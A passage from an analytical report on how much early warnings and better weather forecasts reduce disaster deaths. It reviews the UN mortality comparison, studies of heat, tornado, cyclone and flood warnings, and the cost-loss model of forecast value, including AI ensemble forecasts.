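The 2010 Haiti earthquake killed about 220,000 people by the UN's estimate, in a country of ten million. Spread over 2005 to 2023, that is 116 deaths per 100,000 people a year. Suppose Haiti is one of 62 countries in the low group (the number that rated their systems limited to moderate in 2026) and each country counts equally. Haiti alone would then add 1.9 to the group's average, and without it the 2024 gap would be about threefold instead of sixfold. If the UN instead divides the group's total deaths by its total population, Haiti would add 1.2 in a group of a billion people. Either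 way, a large part of the difference would come from earthquake deaths that no weather forecast could have prevented.

The starting date also affects the comparison. The Indian Ocean tsunami killed more than 230,000 people on 26 December 2004, six days before the count begins. Several of the countries it hit have since built tsunami warning centres. If the count had started a week earlier, it would include those deaths in whichever groups Indonesia, Sri Lanka, India and Thailand have scored themselves into.

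Counting from 2005 also attributes to warning systems deaths that happened before they existed. If a country lost 5 people per 100,000 a year until 2017, then built a good system and lost 1 a year from 2018, it would enter the high group with a mortality ratio of 3.7, because 13 of the 19 years came before the system. Many countries have improved their scores recently. Among small island states that were reporting by 2015, the average score had risen more than sixfold by 2022.

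The death counts are uncertain. The UN advises governments to concentrate on deaths that a hazard causes directly and quickly, which excludes most drought deaths, and lets each government choose its own cut-off date. More than 100 countries, mainly poor and middle-income ones, have no working system for registering deaths. Even where records are good, the method of counting can greatly change the count. After Hurricane Ike in 2008, a review of Texas death records found four deaths due to the hurricane, while a special surveillance effort found 74.

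Revisions to the database can also account for most of the change between editions of the UN's figures. The UN put the world's mortality ratio at 0.84 per 100,000 for 2012–2021 and, an edition later, at 1.15 for 2013–2022. The two decades share nine years, so if the underlying records had stayed the same, 2022 would have needed about 3.1 more deaths per 100,000 than 2012, or some 250,000 more deaths worldwide. No storm, flood or earthquake in 2022 came near that. Most of the rise must have come from governments revising earlier years, new countries entering the database, or some governments including pandemic deaths, since the UN agreement also covers epidemics. A ratio that can shift by more than a third in this way is too uncertain to support a figure as precise as 6.1.

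### The case for the figure

The gap has appeared in five editions in a row, while the number of countries reporting a system rose from 95 to 136. If one or two unusual countries had produced it, it would probably have fluctuated as they changed groups or new countries joined, but it has stayed close to sixfold since 2023. The five editions are weaker evidence than five separate studies would be, because they mostly count the same deaths. The 2022 and 2024 editions, for example, have 17 years of data in common.

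Several of the flaws make warning systems look less effective. Poor countries probably leave a larger share of their disaster deaths unrecorded than rich ones do, which makes the low-scoring group look safer than it is. Deaths from before a system existed raise the high-scoring group's average, as in the country that built its system in 2018. If governments misjudge their own scores at random, some countries with good systems end up in the low-scoring group and some with bad systems in the high-scoring group, which narrows the gap. Correcting only these flaws would widen the gap beyond sixfold.

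There is little doubt that warnings can prevent deaths and injuries. In August 2024 the Barbados weather service upgraded a thunderstorm watch to a warning just before an outdoor concert, and the organisers postponed the event and evacuated the site. Lightning then struck several times within five kilometres of the venue, which was full of metal staging. UNDRR counts this as a tragedy averted, though nobody knows whether lightning would have hit the crowd. In Iraq, emergency visits for breathing problems during dust storms fell by 20% after the weather service began sending warnings by text message, app and broadcast, and UNDRR gives the warnings part of the credit. Because this compares Iraq with itself, differences in income between countries can't explain the fall, but milder storms might.

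Studies that adjust for income and the severity of the hazard also find that warnings reduce deaths, so the UN comparison probably has the direction right, but other differences between countries could account for much of the sixfold gap. If good warnings halve deaths, a threefold difference due to income, housing, health care and exposure would be enough to produce the rest. In Hallegatte's data on weather disasters, the death rate in developing countries was 3.4 times the rate in rich ones, and better warnings explain only part of that.

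## Studies that isolate the effect of warnings on deaths

To isolate the effect of warnings, researchers need cases in which the warning differed but the storm, houses and hospitals were the same. They can't arrange this for a cyclone, so the closest substitute is a chance difference, such as a forecast that was a degree too low or a weather office that got its new radar years before others did. Most of these studies come from the United States, where officials record every death by day and county. There is much less evidence from the countries with the most to gain from warnings.

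### Asking people who lived through a disaster

Surveys reach the poorest countries. *Early Warnings Coverage, Determinants of Reception, and Benefits* (Beaudet, Bernard and colleagues, 2025), a World Bank working paper, drew on four surveys. In places hit by a disaster, it found significantly lower casualty rates among people who had received a warning, and those people were also more likely to have taken precautions. The widest of the four surveys is the World Risk Poll, which Gallup runs for the Lloyd's Register Foundation. It covered 142 countries in 2023, and Gallup's *Early Warnings Before Disasters* reported that 70% of recent disaster survivors had received some warning.

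This is a correlation, and people who get warnings differ from people who don't. Beaudet and colleagues found that getting a warning depends on a household's social and economic position, where it lives and whether it has a phone or similar device. The broadcaster VOA reported that 74% of the most financially resilient people in the poll had received a warning, compared with 63% of the least resilient.

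A rough calculation shows how much that difference could matter. Suppose the two groups are the same size, warnings do nothing, and the less resilient are twice as likely to be hurt. People with a warning would still have 8% fewer casualties than people without one. If the less resilient were four times as likely to be hurt, the gap would be 14%. So money alone probably can't explain a large gap in casualties.

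The type of disaster could distort the result more. People usually hear about a slow river flood beforehand and almost never about an earthquake, so a comparison that mixed the two would credit warnings for survival that was partly due to floods being easier to escape. Surveys also understate the benefit of warnings because they miss families with no survivors. If a flood drowns a whole family that had no warning, going without a warning looks safer than it was.

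### When the forecast misses by a degree

Day-ahead temperature forecasts in the United States are typically off by about a degree, and the direction of the error is close to random. Two July days in the same county might both average 31°C after forecasts of 30°C and 32°C. If more people die on the day with the lower forecast, the likely reason is that the forecasts led people to behave differently.

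In *Fatal Errors*, Shrader, Bakkensen and Lemoine (2023) made this comparison across 13.6 million county-days between April 2005 and July 2017. They held constant the actual temperature, the rainfall, each county's usual pattern for the month and anything that affected the whole country on a given date. They also added up deaths over six days, so that a death that came only a day or two early wouldn't count as extra.

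When the forecast average temperature was above 30°C, each degree that the forecast was too low added 0.073 deaths per 100,000 people, about 3% of a normal day's deaths. Forecasts that were too high had no measurable effect on deaths. In freezing weather, the harm came from forecasts that were too warm, and each degree added 0.013 deaths per 100,000, or 0.6%.

More accurate temperature forecasts save lives only because forecasts that are too low cause more deaths than forecasts that are too high prevent. If the two effects were equal, the errors would cancel out over a summer and perfect forecasts would save nobody. Using the measured figures, and assuming errors are equally common in both directions, a one-degree error on a hot day causes an average of (0.073 + 0.002)/2, or about 0.04, extra deaths per 100,000 people.

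Shrader and colleagues estimated that halving the errors in temperature forecasts would save 2,200 lives a year in the United States, or less than 0.1% of all US deaths. Most of those lives would be saved on ordinary cool or warm days, which are far more common than extreme ones. The typical error fell from 1.37°C to 1.08°C over the study's twelve years. At that pace, halving it would take about 35 years.

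Official heat warnings contributed little to this benefit. The results did not change when the team controlled for whether a warning was in force, so most of the benefit came from people who saw the ordinary forecast and made their own plans. Time-use diaries support this explanation. On very hot days, people spent 40 fewer minutes on leisure when the forecast was one degree higher but the actual temperature was the same. Household electricity use also rose slightly.

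The effect may be smaller in countries where few homes have air conditioning. Forecasts seemed to save more lives in US counties with more air conditioning and higher incomes, which suggests people need the means to act on them. They also seemed to save more in counties with higher poverty rates, perhaps because more people there are in danger. These county comparisons are noisy, and the result for the hottest days was no longer statistically significant when the team fitted a different curve.

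The study also affects how analysts should value lives saved by forecasts. At $9.5 million per life, saving 2,200 lives a year is worth about $21 billion annually. But after allowing for the cost of acting on forecasts, Shrader and colleagues estimated that the public would be willing to pay only $2.1 billion for the improvement.

In a follow-up study, Shrader, Thies and Bakkensen surveyed professional weather forecasters about how much accuracy will improve, according to Columbia SIPA's *SIPA Report Finds that Better Weather Forecasts Will Save More Lives* (2026). They estimated that better forecasts would cut annual US heat deaths by about 18% by 2100 under the experts' central projection, and by about 25% under the optimistic projection, which assumes investment in observations and weather models.

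### Heat alerts and city heat plans

Philadelphia set up one of the first heat warning systems in the 1990s. When it issued an alert, the city also opened a telephone advice line, sent staff to visit vulnerable residents and asked neighbours to check on one another. Ebi and colleagues estimated in *Heat Watch/Warning Systems Save Lives* (2004) that the system saved 117 lives between 1995 and 1998, or about 40 a year.

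Weinberger and colleagues (2018) later compared days with and without an official heat alert in 20 US cities, matching days with similar heat. They found no clear reduction in deaths overall. Philadelphia was the exception, with a death rate about 4% lower on alert days, or about 45 deaths avoided a year. That effect may well be real, because the estimate is close to the earlier one and Philadelphia's plan was unusually active, though a test of 20 cities will often produce one significant result by chance. The result for the other cities fits Shrader and colleagues' finding that formal heat warnings add little to the forecast itself.

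The estimate from Ahmedabad, in western India, is much larger. The city adopted a heat action plan in 2013, with public warnings, training for health workers and places to cool down. *Beyond lives saved* (Baker, Srivastava and Schmeising Barnes) repeats the usual figure of 1,190 deaths averted a year, which comes from Hess and colleagues (2018). They compared the link between temperature and deaths in 2007–2010 with that in 2014–2015. Their uncertainty range is about 160 to 2,200 deaths averted a year.

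The years before the plan include May 2010, when a heatwave caused about 1,300 extra deaths in the city. Hess and colleagues adjusted for temperature, but people who lived through that heatwave had a strong reason to behave differently in the next one, with or without a plan. A study of one city and two summers can't separate the plan's effect from the effect of that experience, or from the spread of fans and electricity. Even the low end of the range would be a good result for a cheap programme.

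### Minutes before a tornado

In *Tornado Warnings, Lead Times, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2008) studied tornadoes in the contiguous United States from 1986 to 2002. They found that warnings reduced injuries, by more than 40% at some lead times. Lead times of up to about 15 minutes also reduced deaths, but with longer lead times more people seemed to die than with no warning.

Only about 300 of the 18,000 tornadoes killed anyone, and Simmons and Sutter attribute that last result to a handful of the most severe storms, according to Live Science's *Early Tornado Warnings Not Always Helpful*. Violent, long-lived tornadoes are easier to predict, so they tend to have the longest lead times. Simmons and Sutter's book, *Economic and Societal Impacts of Tornadoes*, reports a milder result, that lead time beyond 15 minutes does not reduce casualties further.

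An earlier study by the same pair comes closer to a test of better technology. After weather offices installed Doppler radar, the share of tornadoes that got a warning rose from 35% to 60%, and expected deaths were 45% lower. Suppose all tornadoes were equally dangerous and a warning prevented every death. The extra warnings would then cut deaths by only 38%, because the share of tornadoes without a warning fell from 65% to 40%. The radar may also have improved the warnings that offices already issued, the newly warned tornadoes may have been unusually dangerous, or tornadoes may have become less deadly for other reasons in the same years.

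False alarms undo some of the gain. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter found that tornadoes killed more people in areas with a higher false alarm ratio, the share of warnings that proved wrong. A one-standard-deviation increase in the ratio raised expected deaths by 12% to 29%. False alarms and lead time had effects of about the same size, so the US National Weather Service could not cut casualties simply by warning more often to catch more tornadoes. A better forecast helps if it catches more tornadoes without adding false alarms.

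### A message on every phone

In April 2012 the United States began sending Wireless Emergency Alerts by cell broadcast, which reaches every phone within range of chosen masts without needing phone numbers. Jiang's doctoral dissertation, *Towards Mitigating Environmental Risks for Sustainable Development* (2025), compares storms before and after that date. The main calculation covers 253 storms from 2000 to 2024 and adjusts for storm type, damage and the trend over time. Deaths fell by 4.3 per day of storm, from which Jiang estimated that the alerts had saved about 3,667 lives, or 282 a year.

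The figure of 282 lives saved a year is hard to believe. The storms in the dataset killed 6,888 people in 25 years, an average of 276 a year, and Hurricane Katrina caused more than 1,800 of those deaths. If the figure were right, storms after 2012 would have been far deadlier without the alerts than storms before 2012 were.

The adjustment for damage may be part of the problem. In Jiang's results, each extra $1 billion of damage is associated with about 0.35 more deaths a day. If recent storms cost more because they hit more expensive property, not because they endangered more people, the calculation predicts too many deaths for recent years, which makes the alerts appear to have saved more lives than they did.

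The estimate is also hard to interpret because tornadoes killed more than 500 people in the United States in the spring of 2011, the year before the alerts began. As a check, Jiang repeated the calculation with false start dates. April 2010 and April 2011 showed no effect, April 2013 showed a weaker fall, and April 2014 showed no significant fall. The 2011 tornadoes could produce this pattern even if the alerts did nothing, because they count as "after" with a start date of April 2011 and as "before" with any later one. Jiang instead took the 2013 result as a sign that the public was still learning to use the alerts. Another check excluded Katrina but not the 2011 tornadoes.

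Deaths in slow river floods, which the alerts did not cover, did not fall significantly. That is the expected result if the alerts caused the drop in storm deaths. There were only 49 of those floods, though, too few to rule out a large change. Phone alerts very likely save some lives, but the dissertation is weak evidence of how many.

### Cyclones in the Bay of Bengal

The best-known success stories come from Bangladesh and the Indian state of Odisha. These are the approximate death tolls for major cyclones on those coasts, with Myanmar for comparison.

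| Coast | Cyclone | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | Bhola, 1970 | 300,000 or more |
| Bangladesh | 1991 | 140,000 |
| Bangladesh | Sidr, 2007 | 3,400 |
| Myanmar | Nargis, 2008 | 138,000 |
| Odisha | 1999 | 10,000 |
| Odisha | Phailin, 2013 | 45 |
| Odisha | Fani, 2019 | 64 |

Deaths fell by about 98% between the 1991 cyclone and Sidr, and by more than 99% between the 1999 cyclone and Phailin. No experiment based on forecast errors or start dates has found a decline nearly as large. Both declines happened in places that were poor at the time.

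The storms also differed, however. Sidr came ashore beside the Sundarbans, a mangrove forest that absorbed much of its force, and its surge was lower than the one in 1991. In *Why Relatively Fewer People Died?*, Paul (2009) listed the landfall site and the surge among the reasons for the low toll, along with warnings, evacuation, embankments and shelters. The 1999 cyclone in Odisha was stronger than Phailin and lingered over the coast. In *Institutions, Poverty, and Tropical Cyclone Mortality*, Tennant (2019) argues that any study of why cyclones kill has to account for each storm's path and intensity, since these largely determine the toll and may vary with how poor a place is.

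Shelters were essential. Bern and colleagues (1993) surveyed survivors of the 1991 cyclone in Bangladesh and found that 22% of the people who didn't reach a concrete or brick building had died, and that everyone who reached one had survived. Many people had heard the warnings that night, but there were far too few strong buildings. By 2007 Bangladesh had many more shelters and tens of thousands of volunteers to spread the warnings, and about three million people left their homes before Cyclone Sidr. In Odisha, nearly a million people moved before Cyclone Phailin.

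Cyclone Nargis shows that a forecast alone is not enough to prevent a high death toll. It struck Myanmar less than six months after Sidr, and Indian forecasters said they had told the Myanmar authorities about it two days ahead. The *Global Assessment Report on Disaster Risk Reduction 2015*, from UNISDR (now UNDRR), links the toll of 138,366 to low incomes and weak governance. It credits falling deaths elsewhere to evacuation roads, medical care, literacy and mobile phones as well as better forecasts.

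Splitting the credit for preventing deaths between warnings and shelters is partly a mistake, because the effect of each depends on the other. In an invented example, a cyclone would kill 100 people on a coast with neither. Warnings alone might cut that to 90, since people have nowhere to go, and shelters alone to 80, since few people know when to use them. With both, 20 die. Adding warnings therefore cuts deaths by 75% on a coast that already has shelters, but by only 10% on a coast without them. An analyst who applies the effect of warnings in Bangladesh, which has shelters, to a country without them will overestimate how many deaths warnings would prevent there.

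A rough split of the fall in deaths from the 1991 cyclone to Sidr gives a similar figure for the combined effect. Deaths fell about 41-fold. If the gentler surge and the landfall site account for a factor of five, and embankments and sturdier houses for a factor of two, a factor of about four remains. Warnings, volunteers and shelters together would then have cut deaths by about three-quarters. The factors of five and two are guesses, and nobody has measured them well.

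### How large a reduction, by hazard

| Hazard | Reduction in deaths | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Heat, better forecasts | 18–25% of heat deaths by 2100 | US projection |
| Heat, official alerts | None clear; about 4% in Philadelphia | 20 US cities |
| Heat, city plan | About 160 to 2,200 deaths a year | Ahmedabad, before and after |
| Tornadoes | Up to about 45% | US radar rollout |
| Cyclones | Perhaps 75% for warnings, volunteers and shelters together | Bangladesh, partly guesswork |
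| Tsunamis | No good estimate | |
| River and flash floods | No good estimate | |

Where shelters already exist, it is reasonable to assume that warnings cut deaths by a quarter to a half in storms that people can shelter from. Hallegatte assumes 47%, near the top of that range. The UN comparison would imply 83%, well above it. Only the Bay of Bengal record comes close to 83%, and it includes the effects of shelters and volunteers.

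Tsunamis are so rare that one event can dominate any average. UNDRR's *Empowering local communities for early action* attributes half of the nearly 4,000 deaths in the 2018 Sulawesi tsunami to warnings that didn't arrive in time. By that estimate, faster warnings could have saved at most about 2,000 people, and fewer if some had no high ground within reach. The warning network that countries built around the Indian Ocean after 2004 had not faced a tsunami of that size by the time of the UNISDR report.

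The most serious gap in this evidence is on floods, especially in low-income countries. The deadliest event in Indonesia in 2025 was a cyclone that brought floods and landslides to three provinces of Sumatra, according to The Jakarta Post's *Climate extremes expose Indonesia's disaster vulnerabilities* (2025). Disasters killed at least 1,530 people in Indonesia that year. Research on flood warnings in poor countries has mostly measured economic effects rather than deaths. *Valuing the economic impact of river floods and early flood warning*, a study of households on Bangladesh's Jamuna River, estimated the value of three or eight days' notice and found that most households got no warning. Surveys in the Indian state of Bihar after the 2019 monsoon, which PreventionWeb described, recorded lost harvests, damaged houses and dead livestock.

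A randomised trial in Bihar may produce the first good estimate of how warnings affect deaths. The research network J-PAL describes a project with Google and Yuganter, a local relief organisation, in which Google's flood forecasts trigger phone alerts and volunteers pass them on. The researchers will measure deaths as well as illness, income and preparation for floods.

Deaths will be the hardest of these to measure, because floods kill few people in any one village. A trial with two equal groups needs about 65 deaths, some 43 of them in the group without warnings, to have an 80% chance of detecting a halving of deaths. If floods killed 5 in every 100,000 villagers a year, the group without warnings would need nearly 900,000 people followed for one year, and more if the deaths came in clusters. A smaller trial could still show whether people moved their families and animals in time, but not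 how many lives that saved.

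## How forecast skill turns into economic value

A trial like the one in Bihar can show whether a warning service helps people, but not how much more they would gain from better forecasts. Cheap AI forecasting offers that additional gain, which meteorologists estimate with the cost-loss model. The model reduces the problem to one person, one hazard and one decision. The Swedish meteorologist Anders Ångström was using a version in 1922, and the American meteorologist Allan Murphy developed it from the 1960s. The formula below follows Richardson's *Skill and relative economic value of the ECMWF ensemble prediction system* (2000). ECMWF is the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts.

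### A shopkeeper by a river

A hypothetical shopkeeper has a shop beside a river. On any day of the rainy season, there is a 5% chance that a flood reaches the shop. If the stock is on the floor when a flood comes, the shopkeeper loses $1,000. Hiring people to carry everything upstairs costs $100 and prevents the whole loss. The cost-loss ratio, the cost of protection divided by the loss it prevents, is 0.1.

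Over 1,000 such days there are 50 floods. Without a forecast, the shopkeeper would lose $50,000 by never moving the stock or pay $100,000 to move it every day, so never moving it is better. With perfect forecasts, the shopkeeper would move it only 50 times, at a cost of $5,000. A forecast can therefore save at most $45,000.

Suppose the weather service has a hit rate of 0.8 (it warns of 80% of floods) and a false alarm rate of 0.1 (it warns on 10% of days without a flood).

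| | Flood | No flood |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | 40 days at $100 | 95 days at $100 |
| No warning | 10 days at $1,000 | 855 days at no cost |

The shopkeeper pays $13,500 to move stock and loses $10,000 in the floods that came without a warning. The total of $23,500 is $26,500 less than the cost without a forecast, a saving equal to 59% of what a perfect forecast would save. Meteorologists call this fraction the relative value of the forecast, $V$. It is 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for a forecast no more useful than knowing how often it floods.

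Dividing every sum by the number of days and by the loss gives the general formula. With cost-loss ratio $a$, event frequency $o$, hit rate $H$ and false alarm rate $F$,

$$V = \frac{\min(a,o) - F\,a\,(1-o) + H\,o\,(1-a) - o}{\min(a,o) - o\,a}.$$

Each term is an average daily amount, as a fraction of the loss. Without a forecast, the cost is $\min(a,o)$, the cheaper of always protecting ($a$) and never protecting ($o$). The last three terms of the numerator subtract the cost with the forecast. That cost is $o$, the loss if every flood comes without protection, minus $H\,o\,(1-a)$, the loss avoided through hits less the price of protecting, plus $F\,a\,(1-o)$ for false alarms. In the denominator, $o\,a$ is the cost with perfect forecasts.

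This is how the result changes with the forecast and the user:

| Cost-loss ratio | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Bill over 1,000 days | Relative value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | $23,500 | 0.59 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | $42,500 | 0.17 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | $37,000 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.1 | $77,500 | −1.10 |

The last row shows a neighbour with heavy machinery, who pays $500 to move it and would also lose $1,000 if it were flooded. Obeying the warnings would cost this neighbour $27,500 more than ignoring them. Floods are rare enough that even a 10% false alarm rate makes 95 of the 135 warnings wrong, a false alarm ratio of 70%.

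### Who gains most

People whose cost-loss ratio is above the event frequency would never protect without a forecast. For them the formula simplifies to

$$V = H - F \cdot \frac{a}{1-a} \cdot \frac{1-o}{o},$$

which falls as $a$ rises, because false alarms cost them more. People with a ratio below the event frequency would otherwise protect every time. For them

$$V = (1-F) - (1-H) \cdot \frac{1-a}{a} \cdot \frac{o}{1-o},$$

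which rises with $a$, since the forecast's benefit is that it spares them needless precautions. The two curves meet at $a = o$, where the fractions cancel and both give $V = H - F$. This is the greatest value the forecast can have for anyone. In the river example it is 0.7, for a user with a cost-loss ratio of 0.05. At that ratio the two habits cost the same, so the user has the most to learn from a forecast.

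Warnings have no value to users whose cost-loss ratio is very high or very low. Acting on a warning is worthwhile only if the user's ratio is below the share of warnings that prove right, here 40 in 135, or 0.30. Floods also follow 10 of the 865 days without a warning, so users with a ratio below about 0.012 do better to protect every day.

The most useful improvement also depends on the user. For the shopkeeper, halving either the false alarms or the missed floods raises $V$ from 0.59 to about 0.69. For someone with a ratio of 0.3, the original forecast has no value. Halving the missed floods raises its value only to 0.09, while halving the false alarms raises it to 0.39.

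Few researchers have measured real cost-loss ratios. The examples in Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* are mostly low: 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading extra fuel on aircraft, and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter.

### Rare events and costly responses

Someone who would otherwise do nothing gains from following a forecast if it gives fewer than $(1-a)/a$ false alarms for every hit, where $a$ is the cost of protecting divided by the loss it prevents. This is because each hit saves the loss minus the cost of protecting, and each false alarm wastes that cost. The break-even point is 99 false alarms per hit when $a$ is 0.01, nine when it is 0.1, and one when it is 0.5.

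The rarer the event, the harder it is to stay under that limit, because there are more quiet days on which to raise a false alarm. These are the highest false alarm rates at which a forecast that catches 80% of events is still worth following:

| Days with the event | Ratio 0.01 | Ratio 0.1 | Ratio 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Better to protect every day | 38% | 4.2% |
| 0.5% | 40% | 3.6% | 0.4% |
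| 0.05% | 4% | 0.36% | 0.04% |

Suppose a flood comes on one day in 200. A family that only has to lift its rice sacks onto a shelf can tolerate false alarms on 40% of dry days. A factory whose shutdown costs half of what it would save can tolerate false alarms on no more than 0.4% of dry days.

A more severe disaster lowers the ratio by increasing the loss, but only the loss that the response prevents counts. In Samoa, early warning could have prevented only about $8 million of Cyclone Evan's $103 million of damage. If the national response had cost $2 million, the ratio would be 0.02 against the total damage but 0.24 against the preventable part. Using the preventable part would cut the number of false alarms worth accepting for each real cyclone from about 50 to three.

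For evacuations, the answer also depends on the value placed on a life. Suppose that moving 100,000 people costs $20 each in lost pay and transport, or $2 million, and saves 50 lives if the storm strikes. At $500,000 a life, the ratio of cost to avoided loss is 0.08, and an official should accept up to 11 false alarms for every real one. At $30,000 a life, the lower of Hallegatte's two values, the lives saved are worth $1.5 million, so the model would not justify evacuating even if the storm were certain to hit. That result reflects the low value placed on a life more than the merits of evacuating.

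### Why probabilities serve more people

If the chance of a flood is $p$ and the loss would be $L$, doing nothing costs $pL$ on average. Protecting costs $C$, so it is cheaper on average when $p$ is greater than $C/L$. That threshold is 10% for the shopkeeper and 50% for the neighbour, so they need different warnings.

Suppose that over the 1,000 days the forecast gives a 1% chance of a flood on 900 days, 20% on 70 days and 90% on 30 days, and that floods come as often as forecast. This adds up to 50 floods, as before. The weather service could turn these probabilities into a yes-or-no warning by choosing a threshold of 20% or 90%.

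| | Shopkeeper's bill | Neighbour's bill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No forecast | $50,000 | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| Warning at 20% or more | $19,000 | $59,000 | $78,000 |
| Warning at 90% | $26,000 | $38,000 | $64,000 |
| Probabilities, each decides | $19,000 | $38,000 | $57,000 |

Publishing the probabilities gives each user the better of the two results without changing the forecast. Whoever sets a single warning threshold has to guess every user's cost-loss ratio.

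Forecasters get the probabilities from an ensemble, a set of runs of the same model from slightly different starting conditions. If 10 of 50 runs produce a flood, the estimated chance is 20%. Richardson tested ECMWF's forecasts of whether more than 1 mm of rain would fall in a day, made five days ahead. The single forecast had no value for users with a cost-loss ratio below 0.2 or above 0.6, but the ensemble had value for users across a much wider range of ratios. The pattern also holds for AI models. In *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026), the single forecast for the next day had value only at ratios between about 0.06 and 0.56, compared with 0.01 to 0.89 for the ensemble.

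Low cost-loss ratios matter for disasters, where a cheap precaution can prevent a huge loss, but small ensembles perform worst at these ratios. The smallest nonzero probability that 50 runs can give is 2%, which is little guidance for someone who should act at 1%. In an idealised calculation for an event that happens 1% of the time, Richardson found that users with low ratios could gain from ensembles of several hundred runs. Physics-based centres can rarely afford that many, so cheaper computing could improve decisions here. More runs won't help, though, if the model itself handles extremes badly. The AI models in *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* (2026) had trouble providing value for rain and wind at ratios below 0.01.

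Forecast probabilities also have to match how often the event happens. If floods follow 40% of the forecasts that gave a 20% chance, many people will make the wrong decision. Forecasters can often correct this by comparing past forecasts with what happened and adjusting the probabilities, but for very rare floods there are few past cases to compare.

### More notice, less skill

With 15 minutes' notice, a family can get indoors. With a day, it can move its animals and food, and with three days, a district can evacuate its hospitals. But forecasts are less accurate further ahead, so the most useful actions, which need the most notice, rely on the least reliable forecasts.

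Golkar, Alves de Oliveira and Alipour (2026), in *Forecast lead time and the timing of crew deployment*, used AI forecasts to measure the trade-off between early notice and accuracy. American power companies borrow repair crews from one another before storms, and a company that asks late may find that the crews have gone elsewhere. The team ranked nearly 2,500 US counties by their predicted chance of a power cut and assumed that crews went to the top tenth. Those counties had 36% of the customers who lost power when the forecasts were made one day ahead, 32% at three days and 24% at five. With perfect foresight, the share would have been 89%.

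A company covered more of the outages by requesting crews three days ahead and getting all of them than by requesting them one day ahead and getting 60%. The team estimates that waiting is better only if the company can still expect to get at least about 83% of its crews. The uncertainty range for that threshold is 63% to 100%, so a company with no rivals for crews might do better to wait.

The problem is worse for evacuations. *Public Evacuation Decisions and Hurricane Track Uncertainty* used the historical tracks of Atlantic hurricanes to model how uncertain a storm's path is at each lead time. If officials want no more than a 10% chance of failing to evacuate before a strike, at least 76% of their evacuations will be false alarms, and in some places over 90% will be. By the rule above, such a policy pays only if an evacuation costs less than 24% of the loss it prevents, or less than 10%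 in those places.

Evacuating faster has much the same effect as forecasting better. If volunteers can reach the last villages in six hours instead of 18, an official can decide 12 hours later, using a better forecast from the same model. *What Is Six Hours Worth?* used US hurricane forecasts from 2014 to 2018 and found that cutting the notice an evacuation needs by six hours can reduce the false alarm rate by more than 10% in some regions.

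The basic cost-loss model misses this because it treats the decision as a single choice. *A Dynamic Decision Model Applied to Hurricane Landfall* (Regnier and Harr, 2006) treats it as a series of choices by someone who knows that a better forecast is coming. Suppose evacuating costs $1 million and prevents a loss of $4 million, and the chance of a strike is 30% three days out. Never evacuating would cost $1.2 million on average, so under the basic model it is better to evacuate now. But suppose that by tomorrow the chance will either have risen to 80%, which happens one time in three, or have dropped to 5%. If a late evacuation still prevents three-quarters of the loss, waiting costs only $0.73 million on average. If it prevents half, waiting costs $1 million, the same as evacuating now, and if it prevents less than half, waiting costs more.

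### When a better score is worth nothing

Average error counts every day equally, but most of the value of a warning comes from a few days. For example, one heat forecast for a city might be wrong by 1°C on each of 1,000 days. Another might be wrong by only 0.5°C on 990 of those days, but 5°C too cool on the ten hottest, when the city reaches 42°C. The second forecast has a lower average error, 0.55°C, but if the city opens cooling centres when the forecast passes 40°C, it would leave them closed on all ten of those days. AI models tend to smooth out extremes at longer lead times, so this risk applies to them in particular.

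Two models with similar scores can also suit different people. *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (Raeth and Ludwig, 2025) compared an AI ensemble, ArchesWeatherGen, with ECMWF's physics-based one, using European weather in 2021. The two forecast temperature 15 days ahead about equally well by the usual measures. The paper then simulated growers deciding whether to protect their crops from frost. With the AI model, costs were up to 15% lower for growers whose plants died only in hard frost, but up to 11% higher for those with more tender plants. The growers' costs are assumptions, so the exact percentages matter less than the reversal in ranking when the danger point changed by a few degrees.

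Golkar and colleagues improved their one-day predictions of power cuts by 17.5% by adding data on soil, snow and tree cover, but this did not clearly improve the choice of counties where crews would wait. The share of outages in those counties rose by 2.8 percentage points, with an uncertainty range that included zero. Some of the improvement may have come from ranking the safer counties more accurately, where no crew would go anyway. The test covered only 72 periods of heavy outages, too few to rule out a useful gain.

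The Brier skill score, a common measure of probability forecasts, comes closer to measuring value. Richardson showed that it equals the average relative value across users whose cost-loss ratios are spread evenly from 0 to 1. For rain above 20 mm a day, which fell on about 2% of days, ECMWF's ensemble scored only 0.06, but its relative value was about 0.6 for the users who benefited most. Those users had very low cost-loss ratios, so the even spread gave them little weight in the score.

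The same caution applies to an estimate from 2014. *Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) argued that a related score, which averages over all amounts of rain, tracks the value of ECMWF's ensemble, and that this value had doubled in 15 years. If a perfect forecast would save the European economy €100 billion, a rise in the score from 0.1 to 0.2 would double the saving from €10 billion to €20 billion. But the average weights each amount by how often it falls, so it mostly reflects ordinary rain, and Europe's flood warnings may have improved by more or less than that.

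### What better hurricane forecasts were worth

The best evidence on the value of forecasts in practice comes from US hurricanes. In *The Social Value of Hurricane Forecasts*, Molina and Rudik (2024) studied all 31 hurricanes that made landfall in the country between 2005 and 2022. They reconstructed the official wind forecast for each county one to three days ahead, and its uncertainty, then compared counties that had the same actual wind and rain but different forecast errors.

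The forecasts affected federal spending on emergency protection. Counties forecast to have winds above 30 metres per second got $36 million more than counties forecast to have almost no wind. Forecasts that were too low led to more damage, which was over $220 million higher per county where the wind was 8 to 10 metres per second stronger than forecast. Errors that large occurred in only 1.7% of cases.

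Molina and Rudik couldn't observe everything that households spent on plywood, petrol and motels, so they assumed that people choose their precautions sensibly, given how uncertain the forecast is. Under that assumption, the marginal value of precision is $2\sigma\beta$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the forecast error and $\beta$ is the extra damage per unit of squared error. With $\sigma$ at 1.4 metres per second and $\beta$ at $5.5 million, each metre per second off the standard deviation is worth about $15 million per storm to a county with hurricane-force winds. Counties with weaker winds gained nothing measurable.

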